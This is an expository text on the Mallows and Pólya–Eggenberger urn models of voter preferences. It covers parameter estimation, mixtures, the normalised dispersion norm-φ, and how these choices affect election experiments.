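When φ is below 1, a ballot is more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the same order as the centre. Suppose the centre ranks A above B. Swapping them on a ballot that also ranks A above B creates one disagreement with the centre over that pair, plus two more for each candidate that stands between them both on the ballot and in the centre. Every other candidate leaves the total unchanged, because either its disagreements involving A and B stay the same or a new one cancels an old one. The swapped ballot is therefore at most φ times as likely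 as the original. Summing over all such pairs of ballots, A ranks above B with probability at least 1/(1 + φ).

If φ < 1 and the central ranking places A above B, each voter prefers A to B with probability above one half. As the electorate grows, the share of voters who prefer A to B approaches that probability, so the majority on every pair agrees with the central ranking. A ranking contains no cycle, so the chance of a majority cycle tends to zero and the top candidate in the central ranking becomes the Condorcet winner. This argument fails under impartial culture (φ = 1), where each voter is equally likely to prefer either candidate in a pair.

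The number of voters needed for all majorities to match the centre depends on φ. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random fluctuations, shows that 200 voters are enough for a probability above 99.9%. With φ = 0.9, the same bound requires about 7,700. Cycles still occur in small elections: with three voters, three candidates and φ = 0.5, the chance of a cycle is 3.1%, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture.

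The number of candidates matters much less. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove that if a rule returns the majority order whenever the majorities form a ranking, the number of Mallows votes it needs to recover the centre grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Plurality, which counts only first places, does far worse. With 20 candidates and φ = 0.5, the candidate ranked last in the centre comes first in about one vote in a million, so plurality scores give almost no information about the order of the weakest candidates.

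### Estimating the centre and the dispersion

Fitting the model to real ballots means finding the σ and φ that make those ballots most probable. For n ballots with a total swap distance D from the centre σ, the log of their joint probability is D ln φ − n ln Z. Since ln φ is negative and Z does not depend on σ, the best centre is the ranking with the smallest D, known as the Kemeny ranking, whatever the value of φ. Condorcet proved this for three candidates, and Peyton Young extended the result to any number.

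Given the centre, the best φ is the one at which the model's expected swap distance equals the observed average, D/n. The expected distance is

mφ/(1 − φ) − Σᵢ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), with i running from 1 to m,

and it rises with φ, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval.

Suppose two voters rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A and one ranks C > B > A. The ranking B > C > A is 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5 swaps from the ballots in total, and the next best, B > A > C, has a total of 6. B > C > A is therefore the Kemeny ranking, and its average distance from the ballots is 1. For three candidates, the expected distance under the model equals 1 when 2φ²(1 + φ) = 1, which gives φ ≈ 0.565.

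The central ranking is the hard part of the model to estimate, because finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) adds that the usual gradient-based methods do not apply, because the central ranking is discrete.

These results concern arbitrary ballots, and the problem is easier when the ballots come from a Mallows model. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, prove that a candidate lands i or more places from its central position with probability less than 2φ^i/(1 − φ). A rough order based on average positions is then already close to the best one, so an algorithm can search near it. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues note, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for such ballots.

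Boehmer and colleagues, in their work on expected frequency matrices, estimate the dispersion without searching for a Kemeny ranking. They try 1,001 values and keep the one whose matrix is closest to the election's own by positionwise distance. On 165 elections from real data, their estimate differed from the maximum-likelihood estimate by only 0.02 on average.

### What a single centre cannot produce

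The Mallows formula has one peak, so the model cannot generate two opposed camps. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, the central ranking is 35 trillion times more likely than its reverse. Raising φ makes every unusual ballot more common, not only the reverse, so the election moves towards uniformity rather than antagonism.

Deviations from the centre are also uncorrelated within a ballot. In repeated insertion, how far one candidate climbs has no effect on how far the next one does. Suppose the centre is A > B > C > D > E > F, E and F belong to the same small party, and φ = 0.5. One voter in 31 ranks E above A, B, C and D. In a real electorate, most of these voters would probably support the party and rank F in the top two as well. Under the Mallows model, only one in 21 of them does, the same proportion as among all other voters.

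The model also puts as much noise at the top of the ballot as at the bottom. Reversing both the centre and a ballot leaves their swap distance unchanged, so the centre's last candidate comes last exactly as often as its first candidate comes first. Real voters may know their favourites well and order the rest almost at random, and no value of φ reproduces this.

Researchers still use the plain model because it is easy to control. Sun and Yokoo (2026), in *MenuNet*, train a neural network to assign up to 2,000 simulated students to ten schools. The students' preferences all scatter around one reference ranking, and φ controls how strongly they compete for the same places. In such data, two groups of students with opposite preferences arise only by chance.

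### Mixtures

The most common extension divides the voters into groups, each with its own centre and dispersion. If group k has the weight wₖ, the centre σₖ and the dispersion φₖ, a ballot r has probability

P(r) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ^d(r, σₖ) / Z(φₖ).

To sample a ballot, a program picks a group according to the weights and then runs repeated insertion with that group's parameters.

The simplest mixture for a polarised society has one group around a ranking and another around its reverse. Boehmer and colleagues give each group its own dispersion. Szufa uses a single dispersion and reverses a chosen share of the sampled ballots, up to one half. His maps each show one election with 10 candidates and 1,000 voters, with a point for each ballot. The plain model forms a single cloud that thins out from the centre, while reversing a quarter or half of the ballots produces two separate groups. Since the two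 centres are as far apart as rankings can be, any noise moves a ballot towards the other centre.

Mixtures can also bring majority cycles back. For example, if three equal groups have the centres A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, all with φ = 0.5, the expected share of voters who prefer A to B is 52.4%, and the same share prefer B to C and C to A. This cycle persists however large the electorate is.

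Two groups of voters with opposite central rankings can produce a majority cycle if one group is more united than the other. Suppose three eighths of the voters all rank A > B > C > D, while the rest follow a Mallows model centred on D > C > B > A with φ = 0.5. Voters in the larger group often swap candidates who are adjacent in their central ranking, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each with 58.3% of the vote. They rarely swap A and D, who are three places apart, so D beats A with 52.4%.

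Fitting a mixture is harder than fitting one centre because nobody knows which voter belongs to which group. The standard method alternates between estimating each voter's probability of belonging to each group and refitting the groups using those probabilities as weights. Many voters also reveal only some of their preferences, such as a few comparisons between products. Lu and Boutilier proved that computing the probability of such partial data under a Mallows model is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Their algorithm avoids this computation by sampling complete rankings that fit what each voter revealed, and it handled datasets with hundreds of items and thousands of users.

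*Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) uses Mallows mixtures to reconstruct unpublished preferences and study how 70,807 applicants to New York high schools would fare under different admission rules. The city releases only totals, such as the number of applicants to each programme and the share of students in each district who get one of their top choices. The paper gives each of the 32 districts its own central ranking of the programmes. Within a district, all groups share that ranking and differ only in dispersion. An algorithm generates preference lists, runs the school assignment on them and compares the results with the published figures. It then adjusts the dispersions, and moves a programme up or down the central rankings if too few or too many simulated students are assigned to it.

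The simulated share of students who got one of their top three choices differed from the real share by 5.6 percentage points on average across the districts. The error was 68 points when every student in a district submitted the central ranking without noise, and 45 points when the noise remained but all districts used the same central ranking.

A good fit to published totals does not guarantee realistic individual lists, so the researchers also tested the method in Chile, where the real lists are available. The average error there was 6.6 points. Lists generated from the totals alone and the real lists led to the same broad conclusions about two ways of running the admission lottery. The fit was worst in the region of La Araucanía. In the province where most of its applicants live, only 13.4% of students' top three choices were among the top three in the central ranking, compared with 32.9%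 nationally. Because all groups in a district share one central ranking, the method cannot represent opposed camps there.

Boehmer and colleagues also describe a mixture with a different centre for every voter. The program draws a ballot from another model, such as a single-peaked one, then draws the final ballot from a Mallows model centred on it. This keeps the structure of the first model but lets voters depart from it. The mixture's expected frequency matrix is the product of the two models' matrices.

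### Uneven noise and other distances

In 1986, the statisticians Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci showed that a Mallows ballot can arise as a series of choices from the top down. The voter picks a favourite from all the candidates, then a second choice from the rest, and so on. At each stage, the voter picks the candidate that the centre ranks k-th among those remaining with probability proportional to φ^(k−1). This places the candidate above k − 1 others that the centre ranks higher, which creates k − 1 disagreements. The disagreements from all stages add up to the swap distance. Giving each stage its own dispersion φ allows more noise at the bottom of the ranking than at the top.

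In a generalised Mallows model, φ can differ between stages. With four candidates and φ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in turn, the top candidate in the central ranking comes first on 90% of ballots, while the last two candidates left are equally likely to appear in either order.

Lu and Boutilier show that repeated insertion also works with a separate dispersion φᵢ for each candidate i, which replaces φ when the program inserts that candidate. The results differ from the top-down version's because a noisy candidate at the bottom of the central ranking can move to the top. If the fourth candidate has φ₄ = 0.8, it comes first on 17% of four-candidate ballots.

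Other extensions replace the swap distance, for example with the sum of the squares of the number of places each candidate has moved. From the centre A > B > C > D, the ballots B > A > D > C and B > C > A > D are both two swaps away, so the ordinary model makes them equally likely. By squared moves, the first is at distance 4 and the second at distance 6, because moving one candidate two places adds more to the distance than moving two candidates one place each.

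The drawback is that the constant Z, which has a simple formula for the swap distance, is slow to compute for most other distances, as *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) explains. Researchers usually choose the distance for convenience, but Alimohammadi and Asgari, in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, propose learning the distance from the data along with the other parameters.

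## Setting the Mallows parameter when the number of candidates changes

A sensible value of the Mallows parameter φ depends on the number of candidates, but two common practices ignore this. Researchers often keep φ fixed while adding candidates to test how a method performs on longer ballots. To cover many kinds of electorate, they draw φ at random between 0 and 1 or use evenly spaced values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

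In their study of how the Mallows model depends on the number of candidates, Boehmer and colleagues list many papers that keep φ fixed as the number of candidates changes or use evenly spaced values of φ, almost always without giving a reason. They conjecture that the first habit rests on an unstated assumption that a fixed φ gives elections with a similar structure for any number of candidates, and the second on an unstated assumption that evenly spaced values of φ evenly cover the range from complete agreement to impartial culture. Both assumptions fail if structure means the share of candidate pairs on which ballots contradict the central ranking.

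### Why a fixed φ does not fix the disagreement

With m candidates, the expected swap distance of a Mallows ballot from the centre is mφ/(1 − φ) − Σᵢ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i). Under impartial culture, a ballot disagrees with the centre on half of the pairs on average, which is m(m − 1)/4 swaps. For φ = 0.5 and ten candidates, the first term is 10 and the sum is about 2.7, so the average ballot is 7.3 swaps from the centre, compared with 22.5 under impartial culture. With 100 candidates, the first term is 100 and the sum is still about 2.7, so the average distance is about 97 swaps, compared with 2,475 under impartial culture. The ratio of the Mallows distance to the impartial culture distance therefore falls from 0.32 to 0.04, even though φ is the same.

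When φ is fixed below 1, the expected number of swaps as a share of all candidate pairs tends to zero as candidates are added. In the insertion sampler, each new candidate moves past at most φ/(1 − φ) others on average, however long the ballot already is. For φ = 0.5, the average is always below one. The expected number of swaps therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of candidates, while the number of pairs grows with its square.

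| Expected swaps as a share of impartial culture | 5 candidates | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| φ = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

With more than about five candidates, drawing φ uniformly from [0, 1] favors elections in which voters mostly agree, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, φ has to reach 0.946 before the ballots show half as much disagreement as under impartial culture, so about 95% of uniform draws produce less disagreement than that. The share is about 65% with ten candidates and 50% with about five.

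Evenly spaced values of the parameter do no better. With ten candidates, the values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 0.56, 0.71, 0.86 and 1 times the disagreement of impartial culture, which are fairly evenly spaced. With 100 candidates, they give 0.09, 0.15, 0.31 and 1 times, so the experiment includes no electorates between a fairly united one and a random one.

### The normalised dispersion

In the 2021 paper that introduced the four reference elections, Boehmer and colleagues proposed choosing the relative amount of disagreement and computing the φ that produces it. They measure this disagreement by the normalised dispersion, norm-φ, which is the expected swap distance from the centre divided by m(m − 1)/4. It is 0 when all ballots are identical and 1 under impartial culture. At norm-φ = 0.5, ballots differ from the centre on an average of a quarter of all pairs, regardless of the number of candidates.

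The 2021 paper used a scale called rel-φ, which runs only from 0 to 0.5 because it divides by the total number of pairs. The following conversions come from that paper, with each rel-φ value doubled to give norm-φ.

| norm-φ | φ for 5 candidates | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.209 | 0.345 | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| 0.3 | 0.321 | 0.477 | 0.641 | 0.815 | 0.898 |
| 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
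| 0.7 | 0.687 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| 0.9 | 0.886 | 0.930 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.991 |

No simple formula converts norm-φ to φ, so the program finds φ by binary search, the method also used to fit φ to real ballots. For ten candidates and norm-φ = 0.5, the target is half of 22.5, or 11.25 swaps. The program first tries φ = 0.5, which gives 7.3 swaps, too few. It then tries 0.75, which gives 14.2, too many, and next 0.625, which gives 10.4, too few again. Ten such steps narrow the interval to less than 0.001, around 0.653. The program then samples ballots by repeated insertion as usual. For any fixed number of candidates, the classic and normalised versions therefore contain the same distributions, labelled differently.

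For large elections there is also an approximation. If norm-φ stays fixed while m grows, φ behaves like 1 − h/m, where the constant h is the solution of

∫₀¹ (1/h − s/(e^(sh) − 1)) ds = norm-φ/4.

For norm-φ = 0.5, h is about 5.7. The approximation gives φ = 0.943 for 100 candidates, close to the exact 0.946, and 0.994 for 1,000. As m grows, φ approaches 1 at a rate that keeps φ^(m/10) close to e^(−h/10). A distance of a tenth of the central ranking therefore has about the same effect with 100 candidates as with 1,000, although it spans 10 candidates in the first case and 100 in the second.

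Researchers have begun to adopt the normalised version. Szufa and colleagues drew norm-φ uniformly for the 80 Mallows elections on their map, which spread roughly evenly between identity and uniformity. If they had drawn φ uniformly, most would have crowded around identity. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) notes that without the normalisation, the transition from identical to random ballots becomes more abrupt as candidates are added. With ten candidates, the last tenth of the φ scale covers 14% of the range of disagreement; with 100, it covers 69%. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) uses norm-φ even though all its elections have eight candidates, and in that case the benefit is even coverage.

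### What each version keeps stable

Neither version keeps every property of the ballots constant. Boehmer and colleagues studied how various properties change when the parameter stays fixed and the number of candidates grows without limit. They scaled each property to run from 0 to 1 between its extreme values.

In their terms, a version covers a property if each setting of its parameter gives a different limit and these limits span the whole range. A version cannot distinguish the property if all settings strictly between 0 and 1 give the same limit. They proved that if one version covers a property, the other cannot distinguish it.

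The proof uses the fact that, as the number of candidates grows, holding norm-φ at any positive value, even 0.001, makes φ approach 1 and eventually exceed every fixed value below 1. If the normalised version covers a property, an election with a fixed φ below 1 must therefore end up closer to complete agreement than an election with any positive norm-φ, so the property must approach its value at complete agreement. If the classic version covers a property, the same comparison shows that, for every positive norm-φ, the property approaches its value under impartial culture.

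Under the classic version, which keeps φ fixed, the chance that the favourite (the candidate at the top of the central ranking) comes first on a ballot approaches 1 − φ as candidates are added. Under the normalised version, this chance falls to zero because more and more candidates are nearly as likely to come first.

By contrast, the favourite's average position equals 1/(1 − φ) − mφ^m/(1 − φ^m), which for φ = 0.5 approaches 2 as m grows. Second place is a relatively higher position among 100 candidates than among ten, so the last two rows of the table give the favourite's average number of places below the top divided by its value under impartial culture.

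| Property of the favourite | Setting | 10 candidates | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of first place | φ = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of first place | norm-φ = 0.5 | 35% | 22% | 5% |
| Average drop from the top, relative to impartial culture | φ = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Average drop from the top, relative to impartial culture | norm-φ = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

When the number of candidates changes, the classic version also fixes the chance that the favourite beats the candidate in second place, or any other given place, in the central ranking. The normalised version instead keeps the chance that the favourite beats the last candidate roughly constant.

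Holding norm-φ fixed instead of φ also affects election results. In simulations with 1,000 elections for each number of candidates, the chance that the favourite was the Borda or Condorcet winner fell as candidates were added when norm-φ was fixed, but hardly changed when φ was fixed.

These patterns follow from the quality of the added candidates. In the classic version, every new candidate joins the bottom of the central ranking, so it is worse than all the others. The normalised version behaves as if each new candidate had random quality.

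Boehmer and colleagues tested this reading by generating 100 ballots with 200 candidates and deleting candidates at random until between 20 and 200 remained. They compared the highest plurality score in these elections with the highest score in elections generated directly with the smaller number of candidates. The scores were nearly identical when norm-φ was held fixed and very different when φ was held fixed.

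Deleting candidates has a large effect under the classic version because it leaves gaps in the central ranking. If 20 of 200 candidates remain, neighbours in the shortened ranking were typically about ten places apart originally. With φ = 0.9, the better of two candidates ten places apart is ranked higher on 68% of ballots, compared with 53% for two original neighbours.

### Football rankings, Spotify charts and the Tour de France

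Whether new candidates are usually worse or of random quality is an empirical question. Boehmer and colleagues looked for sources that produce complete rankings with very different numbers of candidates, and chose three:

- In American college football, media outlets rank the teams every week. Some rank only the top division (between 118 and 132 teams), while others rank two divisions together (between 239 and 258). Each week gives one election of each kind.
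- Spotify publishes the 200 most-played songs in each country every day. One month in one country is an election, each day is a ballot, and the candidates are the songs that appear on every day's chart.
- Each edition of the Tour de France is an election in which the stages are the ballots and the candidates are the cyclists who finished every stage, sometimes fewer than 20.

The best-fitting central ranking is hard to find, so they used the normalised positionwise distance from identity instead of swap distances from that ranking. On simulated Mallows elections, this distance behaves much like the expected swap distance.

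In all three sources, this distance stayed roughly constant as the number of candidates varied. A Mallows model with a fixed norm-φ predicts this, while one with a fixed φ predicts a decline towards zero.

In the Spotify charts, elections with 50 to 60 songs give an estimated φ of about 0.6, while elections with 160 songs give about 0.8. Since φ = 0.6 with 55 songs and φ = 0.8 with 160 songs both correspond to a norm-φ of about 0.10, the higher φ is not evidence that listeners' tastes vary more in the longer charts. An experimenter who fitted φ = 0.6 to the short charts and then used it to generate charts of 160 songs would get little more than a third of the real disagreement.

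The football data can be examined more closely because many of the elections fall into two groups of similar size. Real rankings have no known favourite, so the leader, the team with the most first places in a given week, is used instead. The middle row of the table uses the rankings from outlets that rank both divisions, with the lower division's teams removed.

| Rankings | Leader's share of first places | Leader also wins under Borda | Leader is also the Condorcet winner | Leader's average position, scaled to the number of teams |
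|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets ranking the top division | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.012 |
| Outlets ranking both, top division's teams only | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| Outlets ranking both, all teams | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.011 |

Doubling the number of teams lowers the three properties that the classic version holds constant and leaves the scaled position unchanged, as the normalised version predicts. The first two rows are similar, so the drop comes from the extra teams and not from a difference between the two groups of outlets. Removing the lower division's teams raises the leader's share of first places from 0.49 to 0.63, which suggests that some outlets had put one of those teams first. The added teams were not all worse than the existing ones, despite coming from a weaker division.

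This evidence favours the normalised version, but it is narrow. All three sources rank competitors or songs that plausibly have an underlying order of strength or popularity, and none is a political election. The researchers also could not control the number of candidates. On Spotify, for example, it depends on how many songs stayed on the chart all month, so elections with few candidates come from months with high turnover, which may differ in other ways too.

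### A comparison at 10 and 20 candidates

A fixed φ can also distort the comparison of two algorithms. Busa-Fekete and colleagues wanted to recover the central ranking from pairwise comparisons drawn from a Mallows model. Their algorithm is a merge sort that repeats each comparison until the better candidate is statistically clear. The baseline was a maximum-likelihood method given comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. They tested φ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

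With ten candidates, the sorting algorithm needed fewer comparisons than the baseline when φ was small and more when φ was large. With 20 candidates and the same four values of φ, the paper describes the algorithm's advantage as "even more pronounced". But those values represent much more united electorates when there are 20 candidates, so the larger advantage may not mean that the algorithm scales better.

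| φ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| norm-φ with 10 candidates | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| norm-φ with 20 candidates | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The most divided electorate in the second experiment has about the same relative disagreement as an electorate with φ = 0.5 in the first. Matching φ = 0.7 with ten candidates would have required φ of about 0.82 in the second experiment.

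A made-up case shows how the trend could arise without any difference in scaling. Suppose that algorithm A beats algorithm B exactly when norm-φ is below 0.3, whatever the number of candidates. With ten candidates, this threshold corresponds to φ = 0.477, so A wins at φ = 0.1 and 0.3 but not at 0.5. With 20 candidates, it corresponds to φ = 0.641, so A also wins at 0.5. A therefore appears to improve relative to B as the number of candidates grows, although the norm-φ threshold is still 0.3.

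Repeating the experiment with a fixed norm-φ would not fully settle the matter either. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved a bound on the number of comparisons that depends on (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), the margin by which the better of two neighbours in the central ranking wins. Fixing φ keeps this margin constant, but fixing norm-φ at 0.3 makes it fall from 35 percentage points with 10 candidates to 22 with 20. The bound then allows roughly two and a half times as many repetitions of each comparison, ignoring slower-growing factors. An experiment can hold either the overall disagreement or the difficulty of separating neighbours constant, but not both, so the result may depend on which is held constant.

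The same problem arises when comparing estimates of φ from surveys with different numbers of items. Boehmer and colleagues imagine a company that asks people to rank 5 conventional television advertisements and, separately, 25 provocative ones, and estimates φ = 0.5 for the first group and φ = 0.9 for the second. The norm-φ values are 0.50 and 0.70, a much smaller difference. If the estimate for the provocative advertisements had been about φ = 0.82, the two norm-φ values would have been equal.

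The problem is worse in mixtures of Mallows models. If two groups of voters have random centres and the same fixed φ, adding candidates makes each group cluster more tightly around its centre, so the electorate looks increasingly polarised.

### When the classic version fits better

Boehmer and colleagues generally recommend the normalised version but describe a situation that suits the classic one. Some websites might list the ten best smartphones and others the 20 best. The phones in places 11 to 20 are probably worse than the first ten, so lengthening the list should not make people less certain about which phone is best. The classic version behaves exactly this way, because removing the candidates at the bottom of the central ranking from every ballot leaves ballots that follow a Mallows model with the same φ.

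The classic version also suits questions about first places. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) tests ways of choosing a committee for a divided population. Its voters come from a mixture of Mallows models with random centres, 20 candidates and φ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. A committee made up of each group's favourite represents voters well when φ is small, but it fails the paper's stability test at φ = 0.9 because many voters' first choices are then not the favourite of any group.

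The three settings have norm-φ values of 0.02, 0.18 and 0.75, so in two of them the groups are close to unanimous. But the committee's success depends mainly on how often voters put their group's favourite first. With 20 candidates, they do so on 50% of ballots at φ = 0.5 and 11% at φ = 0.9. With 100 candidates, the figures would be 50% and 10%. If norm-φ were fixed instead, the share would fall with every added candidate, and the same committee would look worse only because there were more candidates.

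## The urn model: votes that copy earlier votes

Ballots from the Pólya–Eggenberger urn model resemble each other because some voters copy a ballot that an earlier voter cast, which produces blocs of identical rankings. The model has no central ranking, unlike the Mallows model, whose ballots scatter around one.

### The procedure

The urn starts with m! balls, one for each possible ranking of the m candidates. To generate a vote, a program draws a ball at random, records its ranking, and returns it with α × m! copies. It repeats this until it has n votes. The contagion parameter α can be zero or any positive number, and a larger α means more copying.

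With three candidates and α = 0.5, the urn starts with six balls, one for each ranking, and gains three more of the drawn ranking after each draw. If the first ballot is B > A > C, four of the nine balls then have that ranking, so the second voter repeats it with probability 4/9 and casts each of the other five rankings with probability 1/9. If the second ballot is C > A > B, the urn then holds four balls for each of these two rankings and one for each of the other four, so the third voter repeats one of the first two ballots with probability 8/12.

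Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya described the scheme in 1923. Researchers have used it to model contagion (Pritchard and Wilson, 2017, *Multi-District Preference Modelling*), because each draw makes the same result more likely next time. Berg (1985), in *Paradox of voting under an urn model*, used it to calculate how the probability of majority cycles depends on how alike voters are.

### Two scales for the same parameter

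Some papers give the number of extra balls, a, instead of α = a/m!. Boehmer and colleagues' guide to experiments credits the division by m! to McCabe-Dansted and Slinko's *Exploratory Analysis of Similarities Between Social Choice Rules* (2006). The two scales are easy to confuse because authors use the same letter for both. For example, *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) uses α = 10 to mean ten extra balls. On the rescaled version, α = 10 would make any two voters cast the same ballot at least 91% of the time.

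Ten extra balls also mean something different for each number of candidates:

| Candidates | Rescaled α for ten extra balls | Chance that two voters cast the same ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.083 | 8.5% |
| 6 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.000003 | 0.0003% |

With ten candidates, this urn is practically impartial culture. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, explain that researchers usually set a to a multiple of m! for this reason. With a = m!, or α = 1, the first two votes match about half the time for any number of candidates. Fixing the rescaled α serves a similar purpose to fixing norm-φ in the Mallows model. From here on, α means the rescaled parameter.

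### Why the order of the votes does not matter

Every ordering of the same ballots has the same probability, even though the procedure seems to give early voters more influence than late ones. In the three-candidate example, the ballots B > A > C, C > A > B and B > A > C come up in this order with probability 1/6 × 1/9 × 4/12 = 1/162. If the two identical ballots come first, the probability is 1/6 × 4/9 × 1/12, which is also 1/162.

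Lackner and Lackner give the general argument. Before draw i, the urn always holds m! + (i − 1)a balls, whichever rankings came up before. A ranking that has already come up k times has 1 + ka balls. A list of n ballots in which ranking r appears n_r times therefore has the probability

∏ᵣ (1 + a)(1 + 2a) … (1 + (n_r − 1)a) / [m! (m! + a) … (m! + (n − 1)a)],

where the product runs over the rankings that appear. This depends only on the counts.

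If a = 0, the formula gives every list of ballots the probability 1/(m!)ⁿ, which is impartial culture. If a = 1, or α = 1/m!, the numerator is the product of the factorials n_r!. The number of ways to order the ballots is n! divided by that product, so the products cancel and every tally has the same probability. This is impartial anonymous culture. As α grows without limit, the probability that all voters cast the same ballot approaches 1.

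Since the order of the votes does not matter, every voter's ballot is uniformly distributed over all rankings, as the first voter's is. Averaged over many elections, the frequency matrix is therefore the uniformity matrix for every α, even though a single election with a large α can be close to unanimous. Any two voters are also as likely to agree as the first two.

### Fresh draws and copies

Before draw i, the urn holds the m! original balls and (i − 1) × α × m! extra ones. Vote i is therefore a fresh draw, taken from the original balls, with probability

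1/(1 + (i − 1)α).

Adding these probabilities over all voters gives the expected number of fresh draws. Faliszewski and colleagues use this sum as an upper bound on the expected number of different rankings in an election, since two fresh draws occasionally produce the same ranking. For 1,000 voters and α = 1, the bound is about 7.5, and an election they generated with these settings had seven different rankings.

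The same reasoning gives a sampler that doesn't store the urn, which for 20 candidates would start with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ balls. Each earlier vote has added the same number of extra balls, so drawing an extra ball is the same as picking an earlier voter at random. For voter i, the program shuffles the candidates with probability 1/(1 + (i − 1)α), and otherwise copies the ballot of a randomly chosen earlier voter.

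Here is one run with five voters, four candidates and α = 0.5. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each voter after the first, and draws a fresh ranking if the number is below the threshold.

1. Voter 1 always gets a fresh ranking, here C > A > D > B.
2. The threshold for voter 2 is 2/3. The number is 0.81, so voter 2 copies voter 1.
3. The threshold for voter 3 is 1/2. The number is 0.30, so voter 3 gets a fresh ranking, B > D > A > C.
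4. The threshold for voter 4 is 2/5. The number is 0.77, and the program picks voter 2 as the model, so the ballot is C > A > D > B.
5. The threshold for voter 5 is 1/3. The number is 0.52, and the program picks voter 3, so the ballot is B > D > A > C.

The result is a bloc of three voters and a bloc of two.

| α | Chance that two voters cast the same ballot | Fresh draws, 100 voters | Fresh draws, 1,000 voters | Chance that one ranking has a majority of the votes |
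|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 36 | 79 | below 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 24 | 47 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 16 | 27 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 8 | 13 | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 7 | 69% |

The second and last columns assume many candidates, and the last also assumes many voters. The second column is α/(1 + α), the chance that the second voter copies the first.

The last column can be calculated as follows when α = 1. After the first draw, the urn contains the first voter's ranking and all other rankings in practically equal numbers, and every later draw adds the same amount to one side. The final share x of the first voter's bloc is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A bloc with share x includes the first voter with probability x, so the chance that some bloc has a majority is the integral of 1/x from 1/2 to 1, which is ln 2, or 69%. For other values of α, the function to integrate is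 (1/α)(1 − x)^(1/α − 1)/x.

### Drawing the shares first

The same elections also arise without any copying. Pritchard and Wilson recall a theorem that the proportions of the different balls in the urn approach limits as the draws continue. The limits vary from run to run and follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for random shares that add up to 1. Given the limits, the draws are independent.

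A program could therefore draw an urn election in two stages. It first draws a random number for every ranking from a Gamma distribution with shape 1/(α × m!) and divides each number by the total to get that ranking's share. Each voter then independently picks a ranking according to these shares. With α = 1/m!, the shape is 1 and all possible sets of shares are equally likely. As α rises, the shape approaches zero, so most of the numbers are almost zero and the few much larger ones become the blocs.

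This two-stage method is impractical for many candidates, because it needs m! random numbers, but it makes the model easier to analyse and interpret. Pritchard and Wilson describe the urn as a process in which new voters imitate existing ones. In the two-stage version, voters never influence each other, but some rankings happen to be popular in their society. Since any given election is equally likely under both versions, we cannot tell from the ballots alone whether voters imitated each other.

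### Identical ballots and no near copies

The urn model produces groups of voters who cast identical ballots, as a party's supporters might if they followed its recommended ranking. Faliszewski and colleagues call such elections fragmented, because they contain several popular views but no range of opinions between them.

Each bloc's ranking is a separate fresh draw, so the rankings of different blocs are unrelated. Two urn voters therefore either agree completely or are no more alike than two random rankings. With ten candidates, the chance that two fresh rankings are within three swaps of each other is about one in 17,000. A real electorate would probably also include voters who share a bloc's first few choices but order the rest differently, and the urn produces such voters only by chance. An experimenter could add them by applying Mallows noise to each urn ballot.

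For the same reason, the urn can produce two large camps but rarely two opposed ones. An election split equally between two rankings that differ on half of all candidate pairs, the average for two fresh draws, has a polarisation index of 0.5, compared with 1 for the antagonism election. In the dataset of Faliszewski and colleagues, urn elections with a large α fell between the identity and antagonism elections, and they became more diverse as α approached zero.

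Small urn elections can also show structure simply because they have few distinct ballots. With α = 1, all n voters cast the same ballot with probability at least 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n. A unanimous election is single-peaked, because any single ranking fits some left-to-right order of the candidates. Lackner and Lackner therefore find that single-peaked elections are quite likely when α = 1 and there are few voters. With ten voters, an election has at least a 1 in 10 chance of being single-peaked for this reason alone, even though the model has no left-to-right order of the candidates.

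### Majority cycles in large electorates

As the number of voters grows, the probability of a majority cycle goes to zero under a Mallows model with φ below 1, but not under the urn model. In the urn model, the share of voters with each ranking stays random however many people vote, and some combinations of shares produce a cycle.

Berg used the urn model to put several earlier calculations into one framework. Particular values of the contagion parameter give cases from earlier work. He treated this parameter as a measure of homogeneity and showed how it relates to existing measures of similarity among voters. He also derived the Dirichlet distribution for large committees.

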